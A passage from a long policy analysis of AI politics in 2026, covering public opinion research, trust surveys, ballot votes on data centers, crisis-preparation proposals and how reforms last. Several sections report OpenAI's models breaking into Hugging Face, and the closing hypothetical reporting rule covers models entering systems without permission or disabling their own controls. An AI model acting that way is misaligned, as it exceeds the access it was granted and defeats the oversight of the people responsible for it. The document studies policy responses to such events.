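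|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it talks about AI's economic side but not when it talks about ethics. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, and judging by the p-values, the estimates for innovation and ethics are too imprecise to tell apart. The data may have been too sparse to detect an effect on ethics.

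In the other direction, when Congress tweeted more about AI, the public's tweets rose by only 2.4 percent. But Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause, since a news event could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. People who use #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably with many enthusiasts. Only 5 to 8 percent of their tweets touched on ethics, while the share in Congress rose from almost nothing to about half, so members evidently picked up their concern about ethics elsewhere.

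All of this happened before most people had used a chatbot. The parents' lawsuits of 2024 and 2025 made an ethical question vivid to millions, and Congress held a hearing on it within weeks of the second suit. We can't tell from the three years Schiff studied whether that was an exception or a lasting change.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics of talk about human extinction often say it draws attention away from harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and turn to actual risks.

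Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They published their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how serious it would be.

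The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a sign that the headlines might distract from those harms. That difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

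This is good evidence that a person can worry about both things at once. Legislatures have less capacity to address both, because committee time and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. California offers some reassurance, since its chatbot law did not displace its law on catastrophic risks.

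Worrying about a risk is also different from acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This kept people from calling every message important, as they tend to do when they rate messages one by one.

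Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did well, and they varied least in strength, so the exact wording mattered less. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The method ranks messages, so one at the bottom may still persuade some people. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues openly argue for mobilizing the public, and they chose the messages, though it is hard to see why they would want the extinction message to do badly, since extinction is one of the dangers they hope to reduce.

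A British trial found a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage mobilized people most. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14.

### An event in place of an expert

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consulting firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. In late July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

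For the August sessions, the firm replaced the three executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, although OpenAI had admitted it three or four weeks earlier. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

Engagious published no sample sizes or scores. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the dangers sound like Hollywood, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the result. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener who distrusts Sam Altman can believe in a break-in that his own company has admitted. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, which also helps explain why it put so little pressure on Congress.

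The focus groups supported specific measures, such as requiring laboratories to report incidents, even in July, when they did not yet believe in catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such measures to the general idea of "more regulation." Liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### Whom people trust

The dial tests changed both the speaker and the message, so they can't isolate the speaker's effect. A clean test would give everyone the same warning but randomly attribute it to a university scientist, a company head, a bereaved parent, a military officer or a member of the clergy. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI risk. General surveys of trust are the next best evidence, but they leave out officers and clergy.

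Americans trust independent scientists more than state governments or Congress to make decisions about AI. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults from May 2026, in which 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make these decisions, compared with 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent did not trust them at all. The network released the poll at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia, so it had no obvious reason to make executives look bad.

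People trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed a national panel of 1,716 adults in February 2025. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, respondents rated scientists in general 3.56 and AI scientists 2.97. They considered AI scientists competent but gave them their lowest score, 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences.

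Politics divides opinion of AI scientists less than opinion of other scientists, which is an advantage for them. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found that opinion on AI had not polarized, although Democrats and Republicans differ on whether scientists have the public's interests in mind. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, found that one in five adults trust nobody for guidance on AI safety.

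Parents do not appear in these surveys, but their stories seem to reach people whom experts do not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported Adam Raine's suicide. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up his case and Sewell Setzer's as examples of the worst AI could do.

### Large majorities and few votes

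Americans became warier of AI and the companies behind it during 2026, and most now say they want stricter rules, though their answers depend on how the questions are worded.

- **Trust in companies.** Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent.
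- **Trust in AI itself.** In February, 58 percent told YouGov (2026) that they trust it "not much" or not at all.
- **How strict the rules should be.** According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.
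- **Whose judgment to trust on regulation.** The Washington AI Network poll offered a choice between an AI company's chief executive and the respondent's member of Congress. Congress won by 34 percent to 26, and 40 percent were not sure.
- **Whether the government is doing enough.** In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes, most voters said in October that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

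The Rutgers question includes a reason with each answer. It has no option for moderate regulation, and people can choose strict rules without accepting higher prices or slower progress in return. The two California polls on SB 1047 showed how much wording can shift opinion. Answers on AI may be especially easy to shift, since two people in five could not say whether they would trust a politician or an executive to write the rules.

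Most people probably do support regulating AI, since many pollsters with different sponsors have found a majority for it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a safety test designed by the government. This support has had little effect on Congress, partly because voters care more about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A senator loses little by ignoring an issue that voters rank so low. Political scientists have found that organized interests and institutions shape the outcome on such issues more than public opinion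 does.

Neither party has a following on AI like the one Republicans had on guns. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 data, political ideology explained only 2 percent of the variation in how people saw AI scientists. The lack of a partisan divide makes it easier to find a cosponsor from the other party, but it also means neither party expects to win seats with the issue. A voter who wanted strict AI rules in November 2026 could find allies and opponents in both parties. Among Republicans, for example, Josh Hawley was an ally and Rand Paul an opponent.

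This may not last. Gallup reports that Republicans trust businesses on AI more than other voters do, but that their trust fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any political group. If one party took up the issue, supporters of regulation would gain its campaign organization but probably lose votes in the other party. Jacobson and colleagues found an early version of this partisan split in the state legislatures.

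### The charges against the speakers

Surveys measure trust in scientists or executives in general, but a particular speaker's funders, employer and past can also affect whether people believe them. John Poindexter's past helped get the Pentagon's betting market cancelled. Opponents of AI regulation have focused on who pays its advocates and what those advocates stand to gain.

Critics accuse effective altruists of buying influence over the AI debate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members rank advanced AI among the gravest dangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports accusations that wealthy donors to AI safety are promoting rules that will favor Anthropic. Two of the most influential donors, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company.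 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' poor opinion of AI. Moskovitz's philanthropy declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond.

The investments are a conflict of interest, and advocates funded by these donors should disclose it. But Sacks's claim about public opinion is weak. The donors' distinctive concern is catastrophe, the theme that moved the public least in every test described above. Americans worry mostly about jobs and children, and would do so without philanthropic funding. Both sides also have donors, since technology investors and executives funded the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores.

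Another charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics who make this charge say a company asks for regulation because it can afford the paperwork and its smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic's answer is that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. A better answer is that the main duties in the state laws fall only on developers above a revenue threshold, which gives startups an advantage. The charge has more force when applied to mid-sized developers about to cross the threshold and companies that give their models away.

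Another version of the capture charge is that companies may ask for rules in order to get weak ones. The thresholds do not rule this out. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have let California stop a dangerous release, and later supported the Illinois law, which gives the state no such power. The test is whether a company supports a bill that would burden it. Anthropic's tentative support for SB 1047 in 2024 passes that test better than any company's signature on a voluntary accord.

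The third charge, that the warnings are scare stories, grew louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or "fear marketing".

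Telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling its product would be strange marketing. People without Anthropic shares to sell have given the same warning for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He is not entirely an outsider, since he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

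A related claim is that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI look powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and caused the alarm. This doesn't address Kate Klonick's narrower objection to how OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in.

All three charges concern motives, but a person with a bad motive can still be right. It is fairer to judge speakers by their records, and by that measure listeners had some reason to trust advocates less after the early warnings about biological weapons.

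Fortune notes that Coxon's post had a larger effect than either Hinton's departure or the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Coxon had given up his job, while most people who signed the statement kept theirs. Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, likewise had nothing to gain from being right. Personal sacrifice may therefore make a warning more persuasive than the rank or number of the people giving it. But Coxon also posted seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, when AI was far more capable than in 2023, so the timing may explain his reach just as well.

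### Data centers on the ballot

Rutgers found that 30 percent of Americans described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. These people are much more likely to have a vote on what gets built in their town than on how a company tests its models.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won nearly everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

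National opinion was less lopsided. In the May poll for the Washington AI Network, 47 percent opposed a local data center and 34 percent supported one. When the pollsters described a package that included lower electric bills, 500 local jobs, money for schools and protection for the water supply, support rose to 50 percent and opposition fell to 24 percent. No single benefit offset the opposition. The November results were more one-sided partly because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. Voters may also have doubted that any developer would deliver the whole package.

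Data centers differ from the extinction warning in that the harm is close to home, residents can describe it without an expert, and the remedy is a yes-or-no vote on a ballot. The decision is also made in a venue where a company's Washington lobbyists have little influence. The British trial fits this pattern, since environmental damage mobilized people most and extinction least.

The votes do little directly to reduce the dangers that worry safety researchers. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, and its models go through the same tests wherever the computers are. Residents who have won may consider the matter closed. The indirect effect could be larger, because local politicians have now seen AI become the deciding issue in an election they care about.

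Some advocates hope to turn this anger into support for broader rules. The script that Engagious tested began with data centers, jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised catastrophe. One of its six proposals would give citizens more say over data centers, and another would require companies to have a kill switch. The script worked with people who had agreed to listen to the whole argument, but nobody has tested it on voters who turned out because of their water supply.

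## Writing AI policy that survives the next reversal

Voters' anger about data centers or chatbots may not last, and advocates of AI rules disagree about how much to plan around it. Some want bills ready for the next scandal, while others think a scandal that helps their cause may never come. Even a law passed after a scandal can lose its funding, staff or purpose under the next government.

### Should advocates wait for a shock?

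AI safety advocates use "warning shot" to mean a disaster small enough to recover from but alarming enough to make governments act. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that anyone can rely on one, and draws a comparison to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France finished along its German border in 1938. German behavior alarmed the French early enough for them to prepare, but they prepared for the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around the line through the Ardennes.

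Leicht thinks small disasters may be scarce. Company safeguards stop careless and amateur misuse, so the first people to get past them may be a determined group planning something large. Near misses rarely make national news, and jobs may disappear too gradually to cause alarm. If a disaster does come, people may not connect it with AI, because a cyberattack planned with a model's help looks much like the work of skilled hackers. Or the shock may concern a different harm, such as a wave of layoffs, which would bring unions and employers into the debate. They have little reason to listen to specialists in advanced models. He also suspects that only the first shock counts, because politicians will have taken positions by the second.

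The events of 2026 support some of this. Most people in the August focus groups had never heard that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, although the break-in did real harm. Attribution took only five days, mainly because OpenAI admitted responsibility. Leicht's claim about a single chance looks too strong for California, which passed laws on chatbots, catastrophic risk and then chatbots again within a year. Congress has passed no law on advanced models after any of these alarms, so its record doesn't test the claim.

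Campaigners for a pause in AI development object more strongly to hoping for a disaster. They find it callous, since their purpose is to prevent one, and they also think it is bad planning. If an AI system running hospital equipment killed patients, early reports might blame a power failure or a faulty update, the hospitals' lawyers would suggest other causes, and the public would have moved on by the time investigators found the real one. In their view, an event alarms only people who already understand what it means, so advocates have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster comes.

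Some go further and think governments could act without one, because advanced AI threatens politicians' own lives, as a war would. The events of autumn 2026 lend this view some support. A researcher's resignation alarmed Congress more than the July break-in had, though nobody had died in either case. But the alarm led to no law before the election.

The argument for preparing is that windows will open anyway, and whoever has prepared will use them. gabsherm cites the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed within days. Its terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. gabsherm advises advocates to write equally short texts and show them to congressional staff long before anyone needs them, but concedes that in all the post's examples the winning text came from people inside government. Outside groups would have to earn the trust those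 insiders had, while competing with an industry that already has a large lobbying operation.

Both camps favor work in advance, but those who expect a window prepare drafts and build friendships with committee staff, and may hold back a proposal that sounds extreme today. Those who don't expect one would rather make the extreme-sounding case in public now, so that more people recognize the danger when they see it.

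People who want less regulation worry instead that frightened legislators write bad laws. The public tends to overreact to harm from new machines, and objects far more to a death caused by a self-driving car than to the many deaths that human drivers cause. Preparing a bill in advance only partly addresses this worry. The surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act had also been proposed years earlier, so their drafters had time to think, but the legislators who voted on them had only weeks. A finished text can even make a hasty vote worse, because members can pass it without reading it. The best protection is to publish the draft early and let opponents criticize it, as the sponsors of the Great American AI Act did. Advocates who keep a bill private until the right moment miss that criticism.

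### Chatham House's plan for the aftermath

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, sets out the fullest program of preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues start from the failure of international talks. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. They conclude that binding agreement may become possible only after a crisis. They don't wish for one, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

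The evidence comes from three crises in other fields. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, and more than $2 trillion in asset value vanished. Governments responded through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. They rebuilt an earlier forum as the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

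WannaCry was a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the government then centralized its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that states should leave hospitals alone, although UN experts had agreed on norms for cyberspace by 2015.

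COVID-19 is a cautionary example for AI policy. Its official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not make governments cooperate. Countries argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that followed has either no guidance or only non-binding guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation.

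Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis leads to lasting rules most often when four things are true:

- Nobody can deny what went wrong.
- The harm falls on all the major powers alike.
- The field has technical experts whom people already trust.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

The last condition has the best support, since finance had strong institutions and the pandemic had a weak one. The condition about shared harm has weaker support, because COVID-19 struck every major power and they still failed to cooperate. Three hand-picked cases can't separate the effects of the four conditions. An AI accident at one company in one country, like the July break-in, would probably not meet the second condition.

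Their recommendations follow from the idea that crises speed up existing processes but seldom create new ones. Governments should draft treaty texts in advance, in modules that negotiators can combine to suit the event, and agree on "red lines" whose breach would start a set procedure. AI safety institutes should have a formal, adequately funded role in emergencies and form rapid-response teams with their counterparts in allied countries. Developers should build in ways to stop a model. Governments should also set up hotlines, rehearse crises together and prepare to investigate causes jointly, which would help with the attribution problem Leicht describes.

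Wilkinson and colleagues cite the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, as a case where a prepared text worked. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment years before governments adopted one in Kigali in 2016. This is good evidence that a draft can remain usable for years, but weak evidence about crises, since governments adopted the amendment when their positions converged, not after a disaster.

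The proposal for the institutes may lead companies to share less with them, because an institute could take a company's product off the market in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' consent, which it gets partly because it is not a regulator.

### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to major reforms after they pass. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a reform lasts when it leads people and companies to make investments that depend on it, and when it weakens or divides its opponents. Later politicians who dislike the reform then find it hard to reverse.

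He cites research by Berry, Burden and Howell on how often federal programs end. In each of its first ten years, a program has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing into something else. If those odds hold steady for the decade, only 60 to 66 percent of new programs would last ten years intact (0.95¹⁰ to 0.96¹⁰). The risk falls afterwards, once a program has had time to gain defenders.

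*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) contrasts two American reforms. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the board that had protected them from competition, so airlines that wanted the old system back had no agency to go to. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left the procedures for writing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists went back to the same committees and the loopholes returned.

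Benefits also have to arrive before people lose patience with the costs. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a wide margin, adding drug coverage for the elderly and charging richer retirees up to $800 a year for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among the poorer retirees who stood to gain most. Protesters objected to paying immediately for benefits they would get later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it.

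*Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023) attributes backlash to the losses a policy imposes, overreach and challenges to existing arrangements. SoRelle (2025), reviewing the book, summarizes its theory as motives, means and opportunities: a group must believe it is losing something, have the resources to fight, and find a venue where it can press its case. In *New York Times* coverage from 1960 to 2019, Patashnik found that backlash episodes became more common after the 1970s. The bailout of American savings banks provoked no backlash, presumably because its costs were spread thinly over all taxpayers.

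SoRelle objects that this definition includes ordinary lobbying, and would reserve the word for groups that feel a loss of status. The distinction is useful for AI because a company that dislikes audits may accept cheaper ones, but lowering the cost of a policy will not satisfy people who believe the government means to police their opinions, as critics of the Disinformation Governance Board did.

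AI safety rules start at a disadvantage under this theory. Much of the research on how policies build their own support concerns welfare programs, which pay people money. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, explains that regulation is harder to sustain because it often concentrates costs on a few companies, while the benefits are distant and spread thinly across everyone. A rule that prevents an AI disaster benefits people who will never know it. Patashnik and Zelizer found that laws of this sort usually last when they shift power to institutions that favor the general interest, or create businesses with a stake in keeping them. Illinois's yearly audits may create such businesses, because the auditors will want to keep the work, whether or not the audits turn out to be useful.

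*Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) offers eight ways to prevent organized opposition. Some fit AI easily, such as dividing opponents. Revenue thresholds do this by exempting startups, so that large and small developers no longer want the same thing. Patashnik's suggestion to rely more on taxes that people hardly notice should worry anyone who thinks voters ought to know what a policy costs. People who want less regulation can fairly object to the whole aim, since a law designed to be hard to reverse is also hard for voters to undo when they change their minds. The same techniques also protect bad policies, such as the durable government support for fossil fuels that environmentalists have fought for decades.

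A rule can also stay in force but stop working. A safety law that applies only to models built with more than a fixed amount of computing power would cover fewer dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less. *The Quest for Durability* suggests that the best policies may lock some features in place and leave others adjustable, but describes this claim as largely untested.

### Ten choices for a drafter

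An executive order takes effect at once but can disappear just as fast, as the reporting duties Biden imposed did. A statute takes longer to pass, but a president who opposes it needs Congress to repeal it. An agency can still stall a statute by not finishing its rules, as has happened so far with the reporting law CIRCIA. Orders suit voluntary testing, which a new government may want to keep anyway, but duties that companies would rather escape need a statute.

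Attaching a measure to the yearly defense bill avoids the need to find time for a separate vote. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the bill for fiscal year 2026. One created a Pentagon committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and must report by the end of January 2027 and dissolve eleven months later. Three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed that it existed. When few members of Congress have debated a measure, few will ask what became of it. Basumallik and colleagues prefer the requirement in another provision that the Pentagon brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone.

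A program with enough money in one place gains staff and contractors who will defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer describe Model Cities, a 1960s program meant to help about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened eligibility to 227 congressional districts without adding money, so no city got enough to care about the program, and a few years later the government merged it into another fund. A single well-equipped testing office would probably last longer than small AI grants to fifty states. But a large budget line is easy to find and cut. Money that stays available for several years helps, though it also weakens Congress's control over the agency.

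The Disinformation Governance Board's name made it an easy target on its first day, and a neutral name avoids that problem. But a name that promises little also gives supporters little to appeal to when a minister narrows the office's work. Both renamed institutes lost some of their subjects when "safety" was removed from their names. Publishing the charter on the first day lets supporters answer false claims about an office's powers. It also gives critics exact wording to attack, which is a reason to write it carefully.

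Sponsors in both parties appear to help a law last. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law backed by all of the majority party than one backed by half of each party. Maltzman and Shipan, however, found that laws passed when one party controls the whole government keep their original form longer than laws passed under divided control. Both findings can be true, because a party in full control can still attract votes from the other side, and a law made by bargaining between hostile branches may contain more provisions that someone wants to amend. Winning over a second party usually means weakening the text. If the text becomes too weak, the activists who would have watched over the law lose interest in it, and Patashnik considers their support crucial.

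Trigger provisions give officials powers that stay dormant until a defined event occurs, so legislators can decide calmly beforehand what officials may do in a panic. A column in The Progressive in the spring of 2026 criticized California for making companies report an AI catastrophe without giving any official the power to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that start automatically, limited by courts and by a duty to be open about their use. Banking regulation has a similar rule, under which a bank faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements once its score for global importance passes a threshold. The Commerce Department had no list of triggering conditions when it restricted Anthropic's models under export law in June 2026. But drafters can list only the disasters they can imagine, and an official still has to certify that one has happened. That official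 may refuse out of dislike for the rule or certify too readily to gain the power.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It wins over doubters and addresses fears about laws written in panic. Patashnik would use short deadlines only for programs that quickly gain strong defenders, such as dental benefits for the elderly, and would give others at least ten years. Incident reporting has no such defenders. A renewal date also lets any senator hold up renewal to demand concessions, as Rand Paul did with the 2015 law on sharing data about hacking. A review clause, which requires a reassessment while leaving the law in force, avoids this but is easier to ignore. Under California's SB 53, the legislature receives yearly advice on the law's definitions but need not follow it.

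If a law's parts are severable, the rest can survive when a court strikes one down or opponents bargain it away. The popular parts survive, but the law may lose others that it needs to work. The 2010 Affordable Care Act still bans charging sick people higher premiums, though Congress has repealed its requirement to buy insurance and several cost controls that economists who helped design it thought most important. A modular AI bill might similarly keep its published safety plans and lose its audits, as the California bill did.

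Parallel state laws keep a rule in force when the federal government is hostile to it, and each one gives another governor a reason to oppose federal preemption. Laws that differ add to the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but copying the first state's text also copies its mistakes.

Some of these risks are visible before a bill passes. Analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and rarely whether it will build a constituency afterwards, so Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver published a checklist of warning signs for them (described in Watson Institute, 2020).

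### One rule drafted three times

A hypothetical rule requires developers of the most capable models to tell the government when a model enters a computer system without permission, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a model disables the controls on it. It covers models in internal testing as well as those on sale. Because the rule describes events rather than theories, a legislator who regards loss of control as science fiction can still want to know about a break-in.

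| | Quiet times | The week after an incident | A hostile new government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Section of the defense bill | Separate bill of a few pages | Amendment to the existing law |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 24 hours for break-ins, 72 for the rest | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | CAISI | CAISI and the victim | CAISI, plus a shared database without company names |
| Penalties | Only for hiding an incident | Larger, with a duty to keep records | Only for hiding an incident |
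| Duration | Permanent, with a review every two years | Permanent, with a review after one year | Permanent, with standby state laws |
| Main danger | Nobody enforces it | Loose additions | Officials ignore the reports |

In quiet times the audience is mostly industry lobbyists, so the draft requires little. It covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, accepts one form for state and federal purposes, and bars regulators from punishing a company for what it honestly reports. It provides ten years of funding and requires briefings to Congress on the number of reports, which gives members a reason to notice if there are none. If a model breaks into an outside system, the deadline drops to 24 hours and the company must preserve its records. Legislators who would reject a general 24-hour rule may accept one for an event they consider unlikely.

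After an incident, the sponsor builds the bill around that trigger and adds a duty to warn the victim, which the public will easily understand. Allied colleagues will then want to attach a kill switch, a licensing scheme or a ban, and each addition brings a new opponent. The sponsor should refuse most of them and put every definition in the statute, so that the agency cannot spend four years deciding whom the law covers. The review after one year is meant to reassure people who fear a law written in panic. It comes early enough to correct mistakes, and the law stays in force if Congress is too busy to act.

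Under a government that campaigned against AI regulation, the rule's defenders have to show that it serves that government's aims. They can argue for keeping its core because stolen weights may end up with a foreign rival, and a break-in by an American model embarrasses American industry. They can give up the larger fines and the stricter deadline, which matter less than the database. Security companies, insurers and rival developers could look up how other models had escaped, much as technicians look up a software flaw in the CVE list, and they would complain if the database closed. States could also pass standby laws that take effect only if CAISI stops accepting reports. These laws would work only if federal law allowed them, so the drafters should add a sentence allowing them while the issue is quiet.

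Companies might still fail to report an incident because they have not noticed it, and in July 2026 the victim spoke first. All three drafts therefore need a clause, missing from the table, that lets a victim file a report without knowing which developer was responsible and requires each covered company to check its records and respond.
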